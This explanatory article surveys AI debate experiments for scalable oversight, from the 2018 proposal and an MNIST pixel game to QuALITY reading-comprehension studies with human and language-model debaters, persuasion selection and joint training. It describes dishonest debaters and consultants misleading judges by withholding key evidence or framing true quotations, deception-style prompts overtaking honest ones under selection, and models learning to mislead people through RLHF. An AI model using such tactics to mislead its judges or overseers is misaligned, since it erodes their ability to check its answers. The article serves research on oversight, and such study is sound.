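# AI debate experiments with answers withheld from the judge: what they show and what they leave untested

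## What debate experiments with withheld answers are

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably check alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict decides which one wins. Researchers have tested the idea on and off since 2018, nearly always by choosing questions whose answers they already know, withholding those answers from the judge, and counting how often the judge is right.

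The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by having people or other models rate its outputs, and a rating is only as good as the rater's understanding of the output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard this makes them to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can judge others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. Still other tasks produce outputs with flaws too subtle for people to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would struggle to judge directly.

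### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Each agent chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to lie.

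Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure at every stage and sometimes been wrong, so the debate should run until one side has nothing left to add, however confident the judge feels. The judge sees a single line of argument, in which each agent chooses its most damaging reply, instead of a full list of considerations about beaches and climate.

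The proposal rests on the conjecture that, in this game, a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A liar has to stay consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If that is right, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues supported the conjecture with an analogy to complexity theory that assumes perfect play, but they treated it as an empirical matter that might hold only in some settings. Within months, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether it would hold for anything beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. A newer worry is that a debater may not need to lie to mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person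 interprets it, so a judge could verify every claim and still be misled.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training a model. The model debates itself many times, and the judge's verdict serves as a reward that reinforces whatever wins. After training, the model can answer users' questions without debating. The hope is that it will then answer honestly by default, because honest answers were the ones that survived attack. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also treat training as part of debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they write that prompting a model to argue with itself approximates debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

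Most experiments instruct finished models to argue and record the verdicts, without training the debaters on the outcome, which takes much less compute. Researchers call these inference-only experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They acknowledged that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged, so they treated their results as a proxy for what training might do. That seems a reasonable first step, but the proxy could fail because a model trained on thousands of a judge's verdicts may have learned which bad arguments that judge accepts, and a finished model has had no such practice. Only a few groups have trained debaters on verdicts, including Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

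### The pixel experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that they had trained in advance to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It got only 59.4% of digits right from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

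The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each declared its digit before play began. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, until they had revealed four or six in total. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the dishonest debater could pick whichever real pixels looked most misleading. The judge then chose the declared digit that better fitted the revealed pixels.

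| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Honest player wins, lie not declared in advance | Honest player wins, lie declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The right-hand column is a demanding measure because Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and credited the honest player only if the truth beat every one. The liar did far better when it didn't have to commit to a lie beforehand, since it could adapt its story to the pixels already on the board. Moving second also helped the honest player. With six pixels and a declared lie, it won 90.4% of games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first.

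In the remaining 11% of six-pixel games, the liar won using only true evidence, which bears on the worry about framing. These wins clustered on particular digits. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because their rules let players reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not rule out an 8 by showing black where an 8 has ink.

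Two features of this experiment recur in later work. First, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters that reason better than the judge but had none, so they let the debaters see more than the judge, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Hiding material from the judge creates an information gap; if the debaters and the judge see the same material and differ only in skill, the difference is a capability gap. Second, contrary to their own rules, they fixed in advance which player was honest. They reasoned that if honesty beats every liar, an agent free to choose would learn to be honest. Although they had proposed training debaters, they trained none. Instead, a search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, trying 10,000 continuations per move. The experiment is therefore evidence about what near-perfect players would do in a very small game.

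They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, and they left formal tests to others.

### Sandwiching

Trying such a method on the hardest real tasks gives no feedback about whether it works on questions that the judge cannot answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong about an oversight project, juan v explains that researchers would not know whether the system had achieved the goal on the tasks that matter.

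The usual way around this is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group checks how well they did. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other. In another, people who cannot program supervise a model that writes code. The experts must not help until the end. In a comment under the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's strict version of this rule, under which no data from the experts may be used in training.

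Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into an experimental design and tried a simple version without debate. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions while conversing with an unreliable chat assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored 66% at best. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Published estimates for experts were 90% or higher on both.

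The experiment was looser than Cotra's design in several ways. Participants could only talk to the assistant, whereas the original design also let them retrain it or inspect its workings. The datasets' answer keys replaced live experts, as they have in nearly every debate experiment since. Bowman and colleagues also told participants the right answer after each question, to encourage them to try out strategies. They concede that this removed one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is recognising without help when a method has become reliable enough to trust. The feedback does not seem to have inflated the scores much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The small sample is a bigger reason for caution, because each task had only five participants, one of whom the researchers excluded for outscoring the model without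 help.

Sandwiching maps directly onto debate, with the judge as the non-expert, the debaters as the capable model, and the answer key in place of the expert. Kenton and Siegel's group described their 2024 study as a simplified form of sandwiching in which the judge was also a language model, but weaker than the debaters.

### One debate, from question to verdict

Most of the early language experiments used QuALITY or a similar dataset, so an invented debate of that type illustrates how the parts of an experiment work together.

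A writer reads a story about Ines, a surveyor for a mining company on a dry moon, who reports that a village well is empty. The writer asks why she does this and provides two possible answers. Either she wants to keep the company away from the villagers' water, or her gauge has failed and she believes her report. The first is correct, and the writer records it in the answer key. At this point, only the writer and the experimenters know the answer.

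The experimenters give the full story to two copies of a language model and tell each copy which answer to defend. Neither copy receives the answer key, but both can probably work out from the story which answer is better supported, including the copy that has to argue for the broken gauge. The judge gets the question and the two answers, but not the story.

The copy arguing that the gauge was broken begins by quoting the story: "The needle lay dead against its pin." A program confirms to the judge that these words are in the text, and the quotation looks decisive. The other copy answers with the sentences that follow: "She tapped the glass and the needle swung to wet. She wrote: dry." The first copy then quotes an earlier page, where Ines complains that the gauge has misled her twice that week, and argues that she had good reason to distrust the second reading. The other copy quotes her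 muttering, as she packs up, that they can drill somewhere nobody drinks. The experimenters limit the debate's length because, as Bowman explains in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, debaters with enough turns would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments.

The judge still does not know the answer. She has four true quotations and two readings of them, and she gives the villagers' water an 80% chance of being correct. The experimenters check the answer key only after she gives this verdict, and they mark it correct. They repeat the procedure over a few hundred questions, and the share of correct verdicts is the judge accuracy that most of these studies report. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), which used human debaters, found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with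 consultancy, in which they heard a single human advocate.

If this were a training run, the copy that argued for the villagers' water would receive a positive reward and its opponent a negative one, in proportion to the judge's confidence and regardless of the answer key. Had the judge put 80% on the broken gauge, the copy defending it would have received an equally large reward.

### Where the answer stands when the judge decides

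Somebody knew why Ines lied about the well, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Those answers may be missing for quite different reasons.

Some questions have answers that will come to light only later or at great expense. Bowman's talk gives the example of asking a model for molecules worth exploring as drugs against a new disease. Laboratory work and trials would eventually show whether the suggestions were any good, but someone has to decide now whether to pursue them. Forecasting and stock picking pose the same problem. Cotra gives stock picking as an example of a field where models might one day beat every human, leaving no expert who outperforms the model, as sandwiching experiments require. Researchers could score debates on such questions if they were willing to wait for the answers. In the closest work so far, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025)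 reports that forecasts became more accurate when three different frontier models reviewed one another's predictions, but not when the reviewers were identical copies. This was not a full debate, because no judge heard the exchange and no model had to take a side. Bowman planned to train judges extensively on questions with checkable answers and then move them to much harder and stranger ones, but he called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over.

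Other questions may never have an agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contentious matters of opinion. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which every model gave a consistent answer when the question was reworded. Without an answer key they could not compute judge accuracy, so they measured who won, and found that models were more persuasive when defending the position they already held. This result cannot show that the judge decided well, but it bears on the 2018 conjecture about lying, because a debater with the wrong answer may sincerely believe it and so not be lying.

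A question can be controversial and still fall outside this category. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 that divide the public and recruited judges from both sides, but they scored the verdicts against established fact.

Nearly all the evidence on debate comes from questions like the one about Ines, where the experimenters know the answer and withhold it from the judge. The newest work also uses such questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false in each pair, and showed debates about them to people and to language models. Kenton and Janzer's group trained their debaters on mathematics problems with reference answers. They kept these answers out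 of the debate rewards and used them only to measure the effects of training. They did this to imitate tasks such as open-ended research, where no reference answers exist. Kenton and colleagues note that if such answers did exist, a developer would train on them directly and not need a judge.

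## Hiding the source text from the judge: experiments with human debaters

Hiding all or most of a story from the judge, as in the debate about Ines, creates an information gap without requiring questions that are hard in themselves. In the first experiments of this kind, in 2022 and 2023, people wrote the arguments, standing in for the capable AI systems that researchers expected to have later. The arguments did not help judges in two of these experiments, but debate did help in a third, which became the main evidence in its favour.

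### The QuALITY dataset

All three took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read the texts in full and write ten questions about each, with four possible answers per question.

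Two groups then tried each question. Five people had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three to five people read the whole text with no time limit. If most of the timed group got the question wrong and the untimed readers agreed on the answer, the question went into a hard subset, which makes up half the dataset. New readers with unlimited time later matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions, so the key is good but not perfect.

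Many of the questions ask why a character did something or which description best fits a situation. These questions suit debate because a debater can often defend a wrong answer without inventing any events. To give the debate two sides, experimenters keep the correct answer and one wrong answer, usually the one that earlier readers found most tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

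### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The writers did not know which answers were correct. When a judge chose the answer they had defended, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, since incorrect answers are harder to defend.

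The judges were 194 online workers, who could each open the whole story for 90 seconds. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes they also saw both sides' excerpts, and sometimes they saw both excerpts and arguments. Excerpts raised their accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. On the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions.

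Lack of time does not seem to be the reason. The median judge who saw arguments answered in 57 seconds, and pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar results. Distrust may have mattered more, since 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after being misled. Parrish and colleagues also noted that the opposing writers had not replied to each other's arguments.

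*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added the missing replies. New writers rebutted the existing arguments and could include further excerpts. The 16 judges were also better, having been chosen as the top half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

Reading the replies did not make judges more accurate. Judges who saw arguments chose correctly 72.8% of the time before reading the replies and 72.2% afterwards. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts scored 74.8% at both stages. When the experimenters changed the bonuses so that it paid to abstain when less than 75% confident, judges gave fewer wrong answers, but arguments still did not help. None of the differences between judges who saw arguments and those who didn't was statistically significant.

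Parrish and colleagues suspected the questions rather than the writing. In a sample they rated, both sides' arguments and replies averaged above 7 out of 10, and most replies addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. Some questions had one plainly false answer, which put its defender at a strong disadvantage. Others were matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, so both answers could be defended and the answer key only marked one as better.

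### Judges who never see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues withheld the entire story from the judge. The 19 people they recruited served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's competitive debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. They used only hard questions about science fiction that, according to careful readers, could not be answered from a sentence or two of the text.

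The judge begins by stating how likely each answer seems. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, then take turns. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations, which are highlighted in yellow. A side panel lists the quotations in the order they appear in the story. The highlighting guarantees only the wording, so a debater can still cut a quotation short or misdescribe its context. Debaters can also type unhighlighted "quotations", which the judge has no reason to trust.

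After each round the judge comments, asks questions, updates the probabilities, and decides whether to continue. The scoring rule gives her a reason to stop:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability she finally assigns to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Before the penalty, certainty in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and a 10% chance on the right answer scores about −3.3. The rule rewards honest probabilities, because a judge who exaggerates her confidence does worse on average. A judge who is 90% sure gains by continuing for another round if she expects it to make her 92% sure. The debaters' scores depend only on the final probability of their own answer, so they gain nothing by ending early. Scores did not affect pay. Judges earned an hourly wage, and leaderboards ranked the participants.

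Consultants defended the correct answer half the time. They could write and quote twice as much per turn as a single debater, which matched the limit for two debaters combined. A later section discusses whether consultancy is a fair comparison. Michael and colleagues also ran both debate and consultancy with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of the human experts.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
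|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round (characters, limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges did better in debate than in consultancy, and debates were only 68% as long. A judge who declared 50% confidence and stopped at once would have scored −1. On average, judges scored below that in consultancy and only slightly above it in debate.

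The ten-point gap in accuracy is also barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. Their error percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy, and one more in debate would have raised the *p*-value to about 0.06. They also introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in between. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the *p*-value was 0.049. The result is still some evidence that debate worked better than consultancy in this experiment, but the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

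Judges were also better calibrated in debate, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and how often they were right. Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every format, and those who reported at least 95% confidence in a human debate were right 88% of the time. This matters for supervision because the verdicts judges are most sure of are the least likely to be checked.

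### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues assigned one or more causes to each wrong verdict. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing her mind, so no one could respond to her reasoning. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

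From this, Michael and colleagues argue that debate should improve with practice and consultancy should get worse. Better debaters would find evidence that these debaters missed, and judges can learn to wait another round, but a better consultant would be better at hiding things. The two best judges were already right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge, however, that practice would also help the dishonest debater, and that there may be winning dishonest strategies their participants never discovered.

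Judges had little room for higher accuracy, since Michael and colleagues put the realistic ceiling at about 92.5%. Debaters, who had read the stories, thought 10% of the questions were completely arguable and 3% had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one debate, about doctors in red and green uniforms, neither answer was right, and the debaters argued about what the question's author had been thinking. The judge's official task was to pick the answer that the question's author had marked correct, which is usually but not always the true one.

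### GPT-4 as debater

When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right about equally often, in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

GPT-4 was a poor debater and consultant. It used far less of its quotation allowance than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments. It was especially bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and participants learned to exploit this by asking it to summarize the whole story, which could reveal the answer it was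 supposed to argue against.

Michael and colleagues interpret the four conditions as a trend in which accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy as experts become more skilled. The figures fit this trend, but GPT-4 differed from the students in much more than skill, and its results did not differ significantly from either of the human results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later tested the trend on the same dataset with stronger language models as debaters.

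### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates had no fixed end, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story.

Extra turns have made little difference in other debate experiments. A second turn didn't help in 2022. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used language models as debaters and judge, reports equal accuracy after one turn and two. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with model judges and found no gain over one or two. These results make it unlikely that the number of turns was what mattered. An open-ended debate might still discourage lying, because a debater never knows that a claim will escape rebuttal, but these debates had fixed lengths and so don't test that.

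Questions from the judge also seem like a weak explanation. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could interject in a debate or only read it.

Hiding the story is more promising. In 2022, judges could answer about two-thirds of the questions by skimming, so the arguments had to improve on what people could find for themselves. In 2023, the judges had only the arguments, which would explain why they paid attention to them and scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that when the text is hidden, a judge with no help has less information than one who reads a debate, so almost any honest help would look good by comparison.

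Hiding the story can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy, because the judge couldn't read it in either condition. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides, and found that they do not. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are more useful than one. Both results could be right, since they answer different questions. The 2023 experiment had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the story or any arguments, which would have connected the two results.

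Trained debaters also replaced freelance writers, and the judges practised for months, learned the right answer after every session and met to discuss their mistakes. The judges' skill probably doesn't fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy, which seems to come at least partly from what the debaters wrote. Molloy, who worked with Khan on the later experiments, reports in an online comment that the team gave the 2023 transcripts to a GPT-4 judge, and that it was also more accurate on debates than on consultancies.

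### What verified quotation contributes

Certified quotations give the judge something she can be sure of when any other sentence in the debate may be a lie. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes them as a way to get some ground truth into the debate. Their use also raises the possibility that debate works here mainly as a way to search a document, with two motivated readers picking out the relevant lines.

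One question that Michael and colleagues ran in all four formats shows how this can happen. In a story called *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or wants to use them as scapegoats, which is the correct answer. In the debate, the debater on the wrong side had a strong quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The opponent then quoted a later line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, for the police to find. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and never mentioned the car. The judge asked for evidence on the other side and for the beginning and end of the story, refused to accept any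 more unhighlighted quotations, and chose the wrong answer after 11 turns.

The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but other results suggest the same thing. In the first 2022 experiment, excerpts raised accuracy by about five points and arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debate in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Free prose made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead the judge. If the same holds for people, the arguments, which are meant to be the point of debate, may do some harm that the quotations make up for.

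There is also evidence that debate does more than help the judge find relevant passages. When Pang and colleagues gave 2021 language models the sentences most similar to the correct answer, the models reached 78.3% accuracy, about 15 points below people who had read the whole text. Those models were weak and the search was crude, but the result suggests that finding relevant lines isn't always enough. More to the point, human consultants quoted more than debaters did, revealing 5.8% of the story on average against 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes believable when an opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less quotation.

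Much of this has a simpler explanation. Each debater has a reason to find the line that the other side would like to leave out, so the judge gets better evidence even though she gets less of it. This benefit of debate would be useful wherever there is a long record to search, such as a codebase or a set of documents. It is less clear how debate would help when the dispute is about whether an inference is sound, or when the judge could see the relevant line but not understand it.

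### How far the 2023 result reaches

Michael and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested one kind of question, on short fiction, and one kind of advantage, having read the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that future AI systems will probably also reason and persuade better than their judges, and that none of the work on this dataset simulates those advantages by hiding a text. Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition built up over thousands of cases, may not reduce to a few quotes that a judge can check.

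Their judges also had no stake in the answers. They had no prior opinion about Pashkov's motives, for example, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues did not test whether debate can change the mind of someone who already holds a strong view, or who looks for reasons to keep it. Rahman and colleagues studied this question two years later in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

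Finally, the judges' ignorance was artificial, since they could have caught up with the debaters by reading the text for about half an hour. Bowman, who worked on all three experiments, concluded in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that there were probably few easy accuracy gains left on the dataset, and that debate needed to be tested on harder questions, where even careful judges with their own time and resources would have to rely on the debaters.

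## Hiding the source text from the judge: experiments with language models

With language models, researchers can vary how well the debaters argue and measure the effect on the judge's accuracy, which is hard to do with people. If better arguing made judges less accurate, debate would fail as AI systems improved and people needed it more.

Khan and colleagues studied this question in early 2024, using the QuALITY stories and verified quotations. They had first tried exam-style questions with nothing hidden from the judge, but debate rarely helped, so they switched to texts the judge couldn't see.

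### Debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo

The main debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. Khan and colleagues kept only the clearest of the hard questions, those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers with limited time had. Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so each could reply only to what the other had written in earlier rounds.

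A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so no transcript exceeded 900 words. The limits were needed partly because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when the longer arguments were worse. Model judges also favoured answers in certain positions, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

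| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not measured |

Debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge, but the 22-point gap for GPT-4-Turbo probably overstates debate's advantage. A consultant defends the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

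The result with human judges is more convincing. Khan and colleagues chose 21 judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because real overseers would have no answer key. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Debate did better both when judges only read the transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions (*p* = 0.048). It had also done better in earlier trials on other questions. The figure for people with no help is less comparable because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

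People tended to be underconfident when judging debates, while model judges were overconfident. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict that human judges gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

The most common cause of wrong debate verdicts, present in 67% of them, was that the debater with the correct answer chose its evidence badly. Often it failed to quote a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the key evidence. Michael and colleagues had found the same two weaknesses with human debaters.

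### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without retraining them. Their main technique was best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores best with the judge.

In each round, the debater writes N arguments for its answer (N = 16 in the main experiment), and a program checks their quotations. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, stands in for the judge. It reads each argument beside a dummy reply in which the opponent only insists that its own answer is the best choice. The argument that makes the stand-in most likely to pick the debater's answer goes into the debate. The opponent's arguments go through the same process, and no step uses the answer key.

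One question was whether a narrator sees Gorb, an Earthman posing as an alien, as a hero. The debater's answer was that he does not, and two of its candidate arguments used different quotes to support this. In the first, the narrator refuses to be "bilked" and then bluntly says goodbye. In the second, he admits that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which is weaker evidence. The stand-in gave the debater's answer a 99.98% chance after the first argument and about 95% after the second, so it ranked the first higher.

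To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters. They built these from four models, using different amounts of selection and a second technique in which a model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. They rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a debater rated *E₁* has this chance of beating one rated *E₂*:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E₂* − *E₁*)/400))

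A debater rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. Calculating these ratings doesn't require an answer key, because they depend only on which debater the judge prefers. Khan and colleagues then used the key to split each rating into *C*, the debater's strength when defending correct answers, and *I*, its strength when defending incorrect ones.

### Why more persuasive debaters helped the judge

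When two copies of the same debater meet, neither is more skilled than the other, and the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins. The formula then becomes:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

A 100-point difference between *C* and *I* gives the judge 64% accuracy, and a 200-point difference gives 76%. If selection strengthened both sides equally, the difference would stay the same, and so would the judge's accuracy. More persuasive debaters can therefore help the judge only if the correct side gains more than the incorrect one.

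Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The judge was also more accurate when copies of higher-rated debaters debated a set of 400 new questions. This trend held with three models as judge.

The likely reason is that a story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a debater who searches it well should gain more when defending the truth. More persuasive debaters did use more verified quotations, and longer ones. If this explanation is correct, the benefit depends on the judge being able to verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its own answer is right.

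In consultancy, selection had the opposite effect. It helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, so the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had already trained the models to be helpful and honest, which left more room for them to improve at arguing for falsehoods. The judge in consultancy also never sees a better argument for the other side. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes a similar problem in another experiment on QuALITY. The judge that provided the training reward saw a single argument and no story, so it could not tell which answer was correct or meaningfully reward correctness.

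There are two reasons to be careful with the debate result. First, the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, so the trend is partly a comparison of strong models with weak ones, which differ in much more than persuasiveness. Second, there is little evidence that selection helped human judges. In an early trial, human accuracy was at least 86% with GPT-4 debaters without any selection, against 88% with best-of-16 selection on different questions. Human accuracy was lower with debaters built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but those were weaker models.

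Later work on the same dataset found a similar trend with model judges. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, 2025) left the debater model unchanged and evolved its instructions. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the less successful half of the prompts and had a model write variants of the rest. In one run, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure comes from very few questions, and the prompts included a deliberately inept style, which would make a correlation easier to find.

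Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts to help the judge reach the right answer, a method that requires an answer key. Prompts selected only for winning did at least as well on new questions. In another run, however, deception-style prompts overtook the rationality prompts in the last two generations. With longer selection, the prompts that win may therefore no longer be the ones that inform the judge.

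### Training the debater and the judge together

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported an earlier attempt to train debaters on verdicts, using versions of Claude 2. Each debater gave one argument without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge model's score for its own answer minus the judge's score for the opponent's answer. The experimenters trained the judge at the same time, but on the answer key.

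| Judge's training steps | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy of a judge with no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

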